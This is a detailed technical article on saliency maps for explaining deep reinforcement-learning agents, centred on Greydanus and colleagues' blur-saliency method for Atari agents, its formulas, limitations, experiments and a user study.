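# Saliency maps for deep reinforcement-learning policies: from Atari agents to driving agents

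## What a saliency map of an agent is

A saliency map is an image-sized grid of scores that shows how much each region of an input image affects a chosen output of a neural network. Researchers usually lay it over the image as a colour, bright where the score is high. The technique comes from image classification, where the output is a score for a label such as "dog". In deep reinforcement learning, the network controls something, such as a paddle in an Atari game, a robot arm or a car. Its output is an action or a forecast of reward, and the map shows which parts of the current view affect that output.

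Such an agent follows rules it learned in training, not rules that someone wrote. Training adjusts the network's weights until the agent scores well, but an agent can score well for bad reasons. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) looked for those reasons by blurring one small region of a game frame at a time and recording how much the network's output changed. Their method, blur saliency, is one of several, which differ in what they alter or differentiate and therefore in what a bright patch on the map means.

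### From frames to actions

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step $t$ the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a reward $r_t$, which is a number. Training pushes it towards a large return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$R_t=\sum_{\tau=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{\tau-t}r_\tau$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. A vision-based agent observes a video frame or a short stack of frames. A convolutional network, whose early layers slide small filters across the image, turns the pixels into an action.

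An agent's policy, or actor, maps observations to actions or action probabilities. Its value estimate, or critic, predicts the return, either as $V(s)$, the expected return from state $s$, or as $Q(s,a)$, the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The advantage of that action is $A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$. A deep Q-network (DQN) outputs one $Q$ value per action, and the agent takes the action with the highest value.

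An actor-critic agent has separate outputs for policy and value. The Atari agents of Greydanus and colleagues compute both in one network: an 80-by-80 grey frame passes through four convolutional layers and a memory layer of 256 units, and comes out as $n+1$ numbers for a game with $n$ actions. The last number is the value estimate. The others are logits, raw scores $z_1,\dots,z_n$ that a softmax turns into action probabilities:

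$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

Each frame therefore has an actor map and a critic map, and the two can look different. The actor map also depends on whether it is computed from logits or probabilities. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so logits of 2 and 0 give the same policy as 3 and 1. When one action's logit is much higher than the others, it can change a lot while the action's probability hardly changes. With two actions, for example, if one logit is 0, raising the other from 5 to 7 increases that action's probability only from 0.993 to 0.999.

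When actions are continuous, meaning real numbers such as a steering angle, a policy typically outputs the mean of a probability distribution and samples the action from that distribution. Such a policy has no logits, so the natural choice is to compute the saliency map for the mean action.

A single frame also does not show which way a ball is moving, so some agents receive the last few frames together. Others have a recurrent layer, often an LSTM (long short-term memory), which keeps a vector of numbers and updates it at every step. A recurrent agent's output depends on every frame so far, but a saliency map normally covers only the latest one. An object can therefore be dark in the map even though earlier views of it, stored in the vector, still influence the action.

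### Maps made from derivatives

Gradient-based maps start from a simple case. If a score were a weighted sum of pixels, the size of each weight would give the importance of its pixel. Real networks are not linear, but near a particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates them, and its weights are the derivatives of the score. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, made the map from the absolute values of those derivatives:

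$$M_{ij}=\left|\frac{\partial S}{\partial I_{ij}}\right|_{I_0}$$

A Jacobian map measures how fast a network's output would change if one pixel changed very slightly. It is named after the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs, and one backward pass through the network produces it. For a colour image, the map can show the largest value across the colour channels at each pixel.

A slope can mislead. Take the function $f(x)=\min(x,1)$ at $x=2$. The input clearly matters, since $f(0)=0$ and $f(2)=1$, yet the derivative at 2 is zero. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deal with this by adding up derivatives along a straight line from a baseline image $x'$, meant to carry no information, to the real image $x$:

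$$IG_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the result is $2\times\tfrac12=1$, the difference between the two outputs. In general, the scores of all pixels add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, so the map measures each pixel's share of the change in output between baseline and image. In practice, a sum replaces the integral, and 20 to 300 steps bring the sum within 5 percent of the integral, according to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019).

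The usual baseline for images is black. The formula gives a score of zero to any pixel that equals its baseline, however the network uses that pixel, so in a game the map can never highlight a black object or a black gap between objects. For robot-arm agents, *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) reports better results with the average input as the baseline.

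Guided backpropagation changes the derivative itself. Most of these networks contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. When a derivative travels backwards through such a unit, ordinary backpropagation lets it through only if the unit's forward input $x$ was positive. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, added the condition that the returning signal $R$ must be positive as well:

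$$R_{\text{below}}=R\cdot\mathbf 1[x>0]\cdot\mathbf 1[R>0]$$

The result, which they acknowledge is not a true gradient, roughly measures which pixels supply positive evidence for the output. According to *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), a pixel stands out only if some path from it to the output passes entirely through active units and positive derivatives. The pictures are much cleaner than Jacobian maps, but that alone does not make them more accurate.

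Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, works at an inner layer. A convolutional layer produces a set of feature maps $A^k$, small grids that each record where one filter responded. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the derivative of the output $y$ over the $Z$ cells of each feature map to get a weight, then add the maps up with those weights:

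$$\alpha_k=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_kA^k\Big)$$

A Grad-CAM map shows where the filters that push the output up were active. The final ReLU removes areas that push it down, which in a classifier probably belong to other labels. Multiplying the enlarged map by the output of guided backpropagation gives Guided Grad-CAM, which has finer detail. Researchers later adapted Guided Grad-CAM to steering.

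Selvaraju and colleagues computed Grad-CAM maps from the last convolutional layer, where the features are most abstract and the grid is coarsest. In the Atari network described above, four halvings reduce 80 pixels to 5, so each last-layer cell corresponds to a block 16 pixels wide, far bigger than the ball in Pong. This may be part of why Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, got their best Grad-CAM maps from the first layer. They trained four agents on Breakout and Seaquest, and found that maps from higher layers located features less precisely and were more often inverted.

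### Maps made by altering the image

Perturbation-based maps need no derivatives. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of an image and watched the classifier's output. If $x^{(i,j)}$ is the image with a patch at position $(i,j)$ covered, the occlusion score is

$$S(i,j)=f(x)-f(x^{(i,j)})$$

or the squared length of that difference when the output has several components. It measures how much the output changes when that patch disappears behind the cover.

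Covering a patch of the frame is easier to understand than a derivative, and the change is large enough for a person to see. But the method is slow. A frame with 256 patch positions needs 256 extra runs of the network, while Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass. The map can also miss redundant information, because if two objects carry the same information, covering either one may change nothing.

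Choosing what to cover part of the image with is harder. A grey square adds its own colour and edges, and Greydanus and colleagues point out that it might make a classifier more confident that the image contains an elephant. They used a local blur instead. Another option is to cover whole objects. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) describes how Iyer and colleagues did this in 2018. They found objects by template matching and measured how the $Q$ values changed when each object was masked.

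### How researchers visualised agents before 2018

Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) brought Jacobian maps to Atari agents in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their network estimates $V$ and the advantages in separate streams, then combines them into $Q$ values. To show what each stream had learned, they computed $|\nabla_s\hat V(s)|$ and $|\nabla_s\hat A(s,a^*)|$, where $a^*$ is the action with the highest advantage, and overlaid the results on the frame in red. In the racing game Enduro, the value map was bright along the road, especially near the horizon where new cars appear, and over the score display. The advantage map was nearly blank on an open road and bright when a car was directly ahead. This fits the design, since the choice of action hardly matters on an empty road. But the evidence is two frames from one game, and Wang and colleagues did not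 test this interpretation by removing the car or the score.

In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) combined Jacobian maps with t-SNE, a technique that arranges high-dimensional data on a plane so that similar items are close together. They recorded 120,000 game states for each DQN agent, took the 512 activations of the last hidden layer for each state, and plotted each state as a dot. Then they coloured the dots by features extracted by hand, such as ball position in Breakout or oxygen level in Seaquest, and looked for clusters. Clicking on a dot brought up the frame and its Jacobian map.

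The plots revealed structure in the agent's play. In Breakout, for instance, one group of clusters held the states in which the agent was digging a tunnel through the left side of the wall, and the agent did not leave that group until it finished the tunnel. Finding this structure took hand-made features for every game and much manual inspection, and a dot's position doesn't show which part of the frame determined it. The Jacobian maps were meant to show that. In several games they highlighted the score digits, which Zahavy and colleagues took as support for the claim that the network based its value estimates on those digits. They suggested training an agent without those pixels to test this further.

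Greydanus and colleagues considered both tools inadequate because non-experts could not read a t-SNE plot without knowing what an embedding is, and the Jacobian maps were generally poor. They attributed the poor maps to the derivative, which reflects the effect of any tiny change to the pixels, including changes that never occur in a real frame, so a high score may not correspond to anything in the game.

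Rosynski and colleagues also found that plain gradients mixed noise with the important features in every environment, but they disagree about gradient methods as a whole. Guided backpropagation gave them their steadiest maps, with highlights that persisted across most frames of a video. It also helped them find a bug in one of their Seaquest agents, which they could not have detected from its score of over 3,000 points, about the same as a comparable network's. The maps for the agent's value stream were strong but chaotic, and when they checked that part of the code they found two mistakes in how the layers were connected. This is better evidence than a plausible picture, because the map pointed to a fault they could confirm independently.

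### Saliency maps among current methods

Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers published up to 2024 and sorts them by what they explain. The largest group, 176 works, explains a whole policy, for example by replacing the network with a decision tree. Another 90 explain a single action in a single state, and only 13 explain a sequence of actions. Saliency maps account for 32 of the works that explain a single action. Of these, 15 use attention mechanisms, which are modules built into the network to weight parts of the image, 10 use perturbations and 7 use gradients. All of them require the state to be an image. Of the 238 works that Saulières counts as explainable reinforcement learning proper, only 55 compare their explanations with those of another method.

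### Three questions

People use saliency maps to answer three different questions: which pixels change the current output, which objects the policy represents, and why the agent behaves as it does over time.

A map can be used to answer the question about pixels directly if it is faithful, meaning it reflects what the network computes and not just what looks sensible to a person. Even then, the answer holds only for one output and one kind of change, and the choice of output can matter a great deal. Wang and colleagues report that in Seaquest, after training with a variant of DQN, the average state value was about 15, while the best and second-best actions differed by about 0.04. A patch that shifts every $Q$ value by 0.15, one percent of the state value, would be prominent in a map of $Q$ but would not change the agent's action.

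A bright patch over a diver in Seaquest shows that those pixels affect the network's output, but not whether the network represents the diver as an object or what it treats the diver as. Zahavy and colleagues show a frame in which the diver is bright in the map and the agent is shooting at it, apparently mistaking it for an enemy. The map would presumably also have been bright if the agent had been on its way to rescue the diver, so the evidence of the mistake comes from the shooting. Settling such a case requires an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the game, the input or the training. For example, one could move the diver or swap it for an enemy and watch what the agent does.

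A saliency map is even further from measuring an agent's behaviour over time. Huber, Limmer and André (2022) note in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that a map of one decision is hard to evaluate because each decision belongs to a longer plan. Researchers still draw conclusions about behaviour from maps, and Atrey, Clary and Jensen found 46 such claims in 11 papers. The Seaquest agent, for example, never collected more than two divers, which Zahavy and colleagues attribute to the rewards. The agent is rewarded immediately for shooting an enemy, but for rescuing divers only after it has brought six of them to the surface. DQN training also clips every reward to between −1 and 1, which shrinks the bonus for the rescue. These causes are not visible in a frame, so a map of a frame could not have shown them.

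## The 2018 method: blur a region and measure the change

Greydanus and colleagues asked how much the policy changes when it loses some information about the area around one point of the frame. Blur saliency blurs that area and scores the point by the size of the change.

### The agent

The agents learned with A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), in which several copies of an agent play at once and update one shared set of weights. An action becomes more likely if it led to more reward than the critic predicted, and less likely if it led to less. Each agent trained on 40 million frames in 20 parallel processes. The discount factor was 0.99, so a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37 percent of its value.

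An Atari frame is a colour image 210 pixels high and 160 wide. The preprocessing converts it to greyscale, crops it to a 160-by-160 square, halves the resolution to 80 by 80 and scales the pixel values to between 0 and 1. In Breakout the crop removes the score at the top of the screen, so a map of this agent can't highlight the score digits, unlike the maps of Zahavy and colleagues, which did so in several games.

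Each of the four convolutional layers has 32 filters that are three pixels wide. In the last layer, each filter outputs a 5-by-5 grid, giving 800 numbers that go into an LSTM, the memory layer. Because the LSTM retains information from earlier frames, the output at time $t$ depends on the sequence of frames so far, written $I_{1:t}$.

### How the blur and the score work

The method first makes a blurred copy of the whole frame, $A(I_t,\sigma_A)$ with $\sigma_A=3$. This Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, where the weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. Next comes a mask $M(i,j)$, a grid as large as the frame with values between 0 and 1. The mask is also a bell curve, centred on pixel $(i,j)$, with a variance of 25 and so a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The mask determines how much of the blurred copy goes into each pixel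 of the altered frame:

$$\Phi(I_t,i,j)=I_t+M(i,j)\odot\big(A(I_t,\sigma_A)-I_t\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The blurred copy completely replaces the frame where the mask is 1, and the frame is unchanged where the mask is 0. If the mask peaks at 1, its value $d$ pixels from its center is $e^{-d^2/50}$, which is 0.61 at 5 pixels, 0.14 at 10 and 0.01 at 15. The blur therefore fades out gradually, without a visible border.

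Greydanus and colleagues describe this as adding uncertainty about position. If the ball in Pong is at $(i,j)$, the blur spreads out its pixels, so the policy has less information about where the ball is. For very small objects, the effect is closer to erasing them. A single bright pixel on a black background keeps $1/(2\pi\cdot 3^2)$ of its brightness in the blurred copy, or less than 2 percent.

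The network then runs on the altered frame. Let $I'_{1:t}$ be the original sequence with only its last frame altered, and let $\pi_u$ be the vector of logits. The policy score is half the squared distance between the two logit vectors:

$$S_\pi(t,i,j)=\tfrac12\left\|\pi_u(I_{1:t})-\pi_u(I'_{1:t})\right\|^2$$

In other words, subtract the new logits from the old ones, square each difference, add up the squares and halve the sum. The score for the value estimate has the same form:

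$$S_{V}(t,i,j)=\tfrac12\left(V(I_{1:t})-V(I'_{1:t})\right)^2$$

Greydanus and colleagues used logits because they gave sharper maps than action probabilities. The paper doesn't explain why, but a likely reason is that blurring any region hardly changes the probabilities of a confident policy.

Scoring every pixel of an 80-by-80 frame would take 6,400 extra runs of the network, so Greydanus and colleagues scored every fifth pixel in each direction. This makes a 16-by-16 grid and takes 256 extra runs. It loses little detail because the mask is wide compared with the grid spacing. Away from the edges of the frame, every pixel is within 3 pixels of a grid point, and the mask centered on that point is still at least 0.85 at the pixel. But the mask's width also limits the map's sharpness. The bell curve is about 12 pixels wide at half its height, so two objects closer than that tend to merge into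 one bright patch, even on a finer grid.

Finally, they enlarged the grid of scores to the size of the original frame and added it to one of the frame's colour channels, blue for the actor and red for the critic. For games with blue backgrounds, they used green for the actor.

A video of 2,000 frames, the length they used for each episode, takes more than half a million runs of the network. Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019), in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, found that blur maps were clearer than Jacobian maps but required a lot of computation. They instead built an attention module into the agent, so that the network produces a saliency map as the agent plays.

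### Details that the formulas leave open

The formulas do not fully specify the method. For example, they describe the mask as a Gaussian with values between 0 and 1 but do not give its peak height. If the mask were a probability density, with values that sum to 1, its peak would be $1/(2\pi\cdot25)$, or about 0.006. The altered frame would then contain less than 1 percent of the blurred copy even at the centre, and the scores would be roughly 25,000 times smaller than with a peak of 1. The method would in effect measure a derivative rather than the result of a visible change.

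The open-source toolkit xaitk-saliency includes a re-implementation whose developers tried to match the original settings (*Saliency Generation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*). It makes each mask by blurring a circle with a radius of 1 pixel, using a standard deviation of 5. According to the mask generator's documentation (*SlidingRadial*), the masks run from full occlusion at the centre to none at the edge. This corresponds to a peak mask value of 1, the only reading under which the blur affects the ball in Pong as Greydanus and colleagues describe.

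The strength of the blur is ambiguous too. Greydanus and colleagues call 3 the variance in the 2017 workshop version, but in the 2018 version they write $\sigma_A=3$, which normally means a standard deviation. With a variance of 3, a single bright pixel would keep about 5 percent of its brightness, three times as much as with a standard deviation of 3. The toolkit uses a standard deviation of 3.

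Greydanus (2017) released the code and trained agents as *visualize atari*, with a notebook that shows how the maps get their colours. Before adding the scores to the frame, Greydanus and colleagues multiply them by a hand-picked constant, labelled a "fudge factor" in the notebook, which is 200 for the actor and 100 for the critic. The brightness of the blue and red patches therefore depends partly on these constants, and a brighter blue patch does not mean that the region matters more to the actor than to the critic. The two scores would not be comparable even without these constants, because the critic's output is in units of reward and the actor's logits have no unit.

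The notebook also scores the actor and the critic in separate calls, although each run of the network produces both outputs. The toolkit computes both maps from the same runs, which halves the computation.

### A worked example

In this made-up example, an agent has three actions, with logits of 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0 on the original frame. The table shows the policy score for three possible results of blurring a region.

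| Result of the blur | New logits | Policy score | Action probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original frame | 2.0, 0.5, −1.0 | – | 0.79, 0.18, 0.04 |
| Large change | 1.2, 0.9, −0.6 | 0.48 | 0.52, 0.39, 0.09 |
| Small change | 1.95, 0.5, −1.0 | 0.00125 | 0.78, 0.18, 0.04 |
| Every logit rises by 1 | 3.0, 1.5, 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.79, 0.18, 0.04 |

For the large change, the differences are 0.8, −0.4 and −0.4. Their squares are 0.64, 0.16 and 0.16, which add up to 0.96, so the score is half of that, 0.48. For the small change, only the first logit moves, by 0.05, so the score is half of $0.05^2$, or 0.00125. Measured as a distance, the large change is about 20 times the small one, but its score is 384 times as high. Squaring makes the strongest regions stand out and pushes weak ones towards black, which is part of why the maps look clean.

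The critic's score works the same way. If the value estimate falls from 3.0 to 2.6, the score is half of $0.4^2$, or 0.08. It would be the same if the estimate rose to 3.4. Neither score shows the direction of the change, so a bright patch over an enemy doesn't show whether the enemy makes the predicted reward higher or lower.

The score also does not show whether the agent would have acted differently. In the large-change example, the first action is still the most likely. But when two actions are nearly tied, a tiny change can reverse their order. If the logits go from 0.51, 0.50 and −1.0 to 0.49, 0.50 and −1.0, the score is only 0.0002, but an agent that always takes the most likely action now takes a different one.

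### Why blur instead of a gradient or a grey square

Greydanus and colleagues relate their score to a derivative. The blur changes the frame by

$$\delta=\Phi(I_t,i,j)-I_t=M(i,j)\odot(A(I_t,\sigma_A)-I_t)$$

If this change is small, the logits change by about $J\delta$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the pixels. Writing $\hat v=\delta/\|\delta\|$ for the direction of the change gives

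$$S_\pi\approx\tfrac12\|J\delta\|^2=\tfrac12\|\delta\|^2\,\|J\hat v\|^2$$

The factor $\|J\hat v\|^2$ is a squared directional derivative: it measures how fast the logits change as the frame moves towards its blurred version.

"Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents" argues against plain gradients because they can point towards images that don't look like real frames. Blur saliency considers only one direction of change at each location, making that part of the picture less distinct, which a person can understand. The paper offers this as a hypothesis about why its maps are easier to interpret.

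The argument against grey squares is that they add colour and edges to the image. Fong and Vedaldi, and separately Dabkowski and Gal, had already addressed this problem in image classification by blending the image with a second one that contains as little new information as possible. Greydanus and colleagues adopted this method, using a blurred copy of the frame as the second image.

Both arguments are reasonable, but neither settles whether the maps are faithful. Atari graphics have hard edges, so frames with a blurred patch never occur in play or in training, though they are closer to real frames than what a gradient step produces. The hypothesis is about how easily people can interpret the maps, and a map can be easy to interpret but wrong.

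The visual comparison with Jacobian maps has its own problems. Blur maps are smooth by construction, because each score covers an area about 12 pixels wide and the grid is then enlarged. The notebook shows the Jacobian map pixel by pixel, without smoothing, so part of the difference in clarity may come from the smoothing alone. The Jacobian map for the actor is also an unusual one. It weights the derivative of each logit by the logit itself and then squares the result:

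$$\Big(\sum_a z_a\frac{\partial z_a}{\partial I_{ij}}\Big)^2$$

An action whose logit is zero contributes nothing to this map, however likely it is. A fairer comparison would have smoothed both maps equally and used the derivative of a quantity relevant to the policy, such as the probability of the chosen action.

### What the score cannot register

In the last row of the table, every logit rises by 1. The score is 1.5, the highest of the three, although the policy is exactly the same as before, since only the differences between logits matter. If $\Delta_a$ is the change in the logit of action $a$, and $\bar\Delta$ is the average change over all $n$ actions, the score splits into two parts:

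$$S_\pi=\tfrac n2\,\bar\Delta^2+\tfrac12\sum_a(\Delta_a-\bar\Delta)^2$$

The first part, an equal shift in all the logits, does not affect what the agent does, and it grows with the number of actions. The policy's training loss depends on the logits only through the probabilities, so it does not directly penalise such a shift. Greydanus and colleagues do not report how much of their scores came from these shifts. Subtracting the average logit from each vector before comparing the two would remove this part with almost no extra computation.

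Even without a common shift, changes in the logits of actions the agent was unlikely to take can produce a high score. Suppose the logits go from 2, −3 and −4 to 2, −4 and −3. The score is 1.0, twice that of the large change in the table, but the first action has a probability of 99 percent both before and after. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) similarly object in *Explain Your Move* that the method adds up changes over all actions, when the aim is to explain the one the agent chose. In one of their chess positions, the program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap a rook and a queen. White's own queen plays no part in the tactic, but removing it makes every move look worse by about the same amount, so White's queen stands out on the map. Their alternative score, SARFA, focuses on the chosen action.

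Blurring also cannot show whether a uniform region matters to the agent. If the brightness is constant as far as the blur reaches, the blurred copy is identical to the original there, so the change $\delta$ and the score are both zero, however the network uses that region. In a racing game, an agent may keep accelerating because a stretch of road is empty, but blurring an evenly grey road leaves it evenly grey. Testing whether the emptiness matters would require adding something to the road, such as another car.

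Narrow gaps are different, because the blur fills them with brightness from their surroundings. When xaitk-saliency applied the method to the released Breakout agent, blurring holes in the wall of bricks strongly affected the value estimate. The method can therefore detect a missing brick but not an empty half of the screen. Huber and colleagues also tried a version that covers each region with a black circle. This would detect an evenly bright region, but an evenly black one would still score zero, and much of a typical Atari screen is black.

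The score also misses what the agent remembers, because the method blurs only the newest frame. The ball can look unimportant if the LSTM already holds its path. The network may also store something from the current frame that affects its actions only later, which the score misses because it covers only the output at the current step.

Greydanus and colleagues knew of the first problem and ran a separate test of memory. They shrank the LSTM's stored values by 1 percent and measured how much the policy changed. This gives one number per frame rather than a map, because the stored values do not correspond to places on the screen. In Pong and Breakout the number was highest just before the ball reached the paddle, and in Space Invaders the pattern was unclear. They considered the result preliminary, because the policy might be most sensitive at that moment to a disturbance of any kind. Shrinking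 the image features by 1 percent at the same moments would have been a simple check.

The toolkit's code has a small error in how it handles memory. It saves each frame after the agent has acted, along with the memory from the preceding frames. But when it computes the map, it uses the memory from one position earlier, so the network skips a frame. The original and blurred runs use the same memory, so the comparison between them is consistent, but the map describes a slightly different situation from the one the agent was in.

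The factor $\|\delta\|^2$ in the approximation above causes a further difficulty. Greydanus and colleagues call their score proportional to the squared directional derivative, but $\|\delta\|^2$ varies from place to place because the blur changes some regions far more than others. Suppose the network is equally sensitive to two objects of the same shape, but one has only 30 percent of the other's contrast with the background. The object with more contrast will score about 11 times as high, because the score scales with the square of the contrast. The score also depends on size, because the blur nearly erases a small ball but softens only the edges of a large, evenly coloured block.

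The score depends partly on how much the blur changes the image. This is appropriate for measuring how much the output changes when a region is blurred, but it is a problem for finding which objects the network relies on most, because the score favours small, high-contrast objects over large or faint ones. Dividing each score by $\|\delta\|^2$ would correct for this, but the result would be unstable wherever the blur changes almost nothing, and zero divided by zero in an evenly coloured region.

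## What the maps showed on six Atari games

Blur saliency favours small, high-contrast objects, so the ball in Pong should stand out on a map of any agent that relies on the ball. On the maps that Greydanus and colleagues made, the ball was dark as it flew towards the agent's paddle, when a person would watch it most closely. They took this as a sign of how the agent plays, but other explanations fit equally well.

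The experiments used six Atari games. The agents played Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders well, and Ms. Pac-Man, Frostbite and Enduro badly.

### Three agents that played well

To study the strong agents, Greydanus and colleagues made saliency videos of three episodes and noted what stood out. They did not count how often a pattern occurred, so the evidence is a few sequences picked out by eye.

The Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95 percent of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. After watching it play without maps, Greydanus and colleagues thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. They changed their minds when they saw that hardly anything on the maps was bright except the agent's own paddle as the ball approached, and that the bright area surrounded the ball after the shot. They concluded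 that the agent had learned a precise series of actions that almost always wins the point. On this reading, it has overfitted to this opponent and hardly needs to watch the ball, because the ball and the opponent move deterministically.

Greydanus and colleagues wrote in the 2017 workshop paper that the agent ignored its surroundings "probably because" the movements were deterministic. They dropped the "probably" in the 2018 paper without adding an experiment to test this. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* lists the Pong claim among those that nobody followed up with an experiment.

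Determinism also can't explain the whole pattern, because the ball's flight is just as predictable before the shot as after it, yet the ball is bright only afterwards. Greydanus and colleagues explain this by saying that neither paddle can change the outcome after the shot. That would explain the dark paddles, and also a bright ball on the critic's map, since the ball's path still predicts who wins the point. But it would not explain a bright ball on the actor's map, because no action makes a difference by then.

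The claim about overfitting has stronger support because it doesn't depend on the saliency map. *Does DQN really learn?* (2022) reports that a standard DQN agent also perfects a kill shot after a few million training steps, always aimed at the upper or lower part of the screen, where the built-in opponent cannot return it. This strategy exploits a weakness of that particular opponent.

In Space Invaders, Greydanus and colleagues could not tell from the play alone whether the agent was aiming at particular aliens or spraying shots at dense groups of them. The maps suggested that it was aiming. The actor's map highlighted one alien, the agent shot at it, and the critic's map then highlighted the same alien, which Greydanus and colleagues interpret as anticipation of the reward. But in the frame they show, the critic's map was also bright over an alien that the agent had just destroyed, which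 could bring no further reward. A better test would have been to count how often the agent hits an alien soon after the actor's map highlights it, compared with how often it hits that alien's neighbours.

This agent may also have been weaker than the other two. The paper reports that all three exceeded human baselines by a significant margin. The training code that Greydanus (2017) released lists mean scores after 40 million frames of 18.2 in Pong, where the maximum is 21, 140 in Breakout and 470 in Space Invaders. For comparison, *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) lists a DQN score of 1,976 in Space Invaders. Greydanus's 2017 scores come from a version of the code with a different type of memory layer, so the agents in the paper may have done better.

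In Breakout, strong agents tend to dig a tunnel through one side of the brick wall. Once the ball gets through, it bounces between the ceiling and the top of the wall and quickly destroys many bricks. The critic's map was fairly dark until shortly before the tunnelling began. In the example given by Greydanus and colleagues, the far left of the wall was bright 20 frames later and stayed bright for another 70. They had expected possible tunnel sites to be bright from early in the game. They say the agent enters a "tunneling mode" within a single frame.

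Part of this suddenness may come from squaring the score. If a region's effect on the value estimate grows steadily from a tenth of its final size, the region starts at only 1 percent of its final brightness. A plot of the unsquared change over those frames would show whether the value estimate really switched. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* later changed the game to test the further claim that the agent has a tunnelling strategy and that the bright patch reveals it.

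### How the maps changed during training

Greydanus and colleagues also saved copies of each agent during training, about 10 million frames apart, and made maps for all the copies on the same frames. Any difference between the maps therefore comes from the network, not the scene.

The untrained Breakout agent's maps were bright almost everywhere. By the end of training, the actor's map concentrated on the ball and paddle, and the critic's map on the upper left corner, where the agent digs its tunnel. In Space Invaders, the half-trained agents' maps were brightest around the shield in front of the ship, while the fully trained agent's map highlighted individual aliens, including the high-value ship that crosses the top of the screen. Greydanus and colleagues inferred that the agent had first sprayed bullets upwards and later learned to aim.

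The maps for Pong changed least. According to the paper, they shifted slightly towards the ball. In a blog post, Greydanus (2017) describes the change as the agent learning to ignore the opponent during the kill shot, because the opponent can't return it. A ball that becomes brighter in the maps with training doesn't fit well with an agent that learns to play without watching it, unless the frames show the ball after the shot.

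The frames came from games played by fully trained agents. This keeps the comparison fair but puts the half-trained agents in situations they might rarely have reached themselves, such as a nearly finished tunnel. The maps are therefore little evidence of how the half-trained agents played. Letting an agent play and counting its shots and hits would be a simpler way to find out whether it fires without aiming.

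### A test with a known answer

For all of these interpretations, nobody knows independently what the agents relied on, so nobody can tell if a map is wrong. Greydanus and colleagues therefore built agents that they knew, or at least had good reason to expect, would rely on particular information.

They took a strong agent as an "expert" and added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of every frame, one for each possible action. Only the pixel for the expert's most probable action was lit. They then used supervised learning to train new "overfit" agents to predict the expert's actions, without using reward. These agents could succeed by reading the hints and ignoring the game. Control agents were trained the same way but with random hint pixels, so they had to use the ball, the paddle and the rest of the scene.

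Training stopped after 3 million frames, when every agent was scoring at or above human level. Greydanus and colleagues could not tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but they could by looking at the saliency maps in all three games, because the overfit agents' maps were bright over the hint pixels.

The hint-pixel result is the paper's best evidence that the maps reflect what the network computes. The method could have failed by not highlighting the hints for the overfit agents or by highlighting them for the control agents. The control agents are especially useful because their frames contained hint pixels of the same size in the same place. If blur saliency simply highlighted anything small and bright, it would have highlighted those too.

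The test was also easy, and the workshop paper calls the example "contrived". The hints sit in a fixed place, well away from other objects, and blur saliency is most sensitive to small, sharp features like these. A real shortcut is more likely to involve a part of the game that a person would expect to see highlighted. The expected answer assumes, too, that the overfit agents had learned to depend on the hints. Greydanus and colleagues could have confirmed this without any map by switching those agents to random hints during play and checking whether their scores collapsed.

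### What 31 students made of the maps

To find out whether the maps help non-experts, Greydanus and colleagues surveyed 31 students at Oregon State University. Most had little or no experience with deep reinforcement learning, according to Greydanus's blog post. The students watched videos of an overfit agent and a control agent playing Breakout, first without maps and then with them, and after each pair they answered the question of which agent had the more robust strategy. The paper gives percentages, which convert to these head counts:

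| | Can't tell | Overfit agent | Control agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos without maps | 5 (16.1%) | 15 (48.4%) | 11 (35.5%) |
| Videos with maps | 5 (16.1%) | 8 (25.8%) | 18 (58.1%) |

With the maps, seven more students gave the right answer, though 13 of the 31 still did not. Students who changed their answer generally wrote that the overfit agent was attending mostly to "the green dots".

The students also said which piece of visual information they thought each agent mainly used. For the overfit agent, 21 named the ball when they had no maps, and 21 named the hint pixels when they had them. So at least three students noticed what the overfit agent relied on and still did not choose the control agent as more robust. For the control agent, the number who named the ball fell from 13 to 10 with maps. Greydanus and colleagues think this is because the maps showed the agent also tracking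 the paddle and the bricks.

The design makes it hard to say how much of the improvement came from the maps. All the students saw the plain videos first, so by the second round they had already watched both agents and knew the questions. No comparison group watched the plain videos twice. The appearance of coloured patches may also have prompted some students to reconsider their answers.

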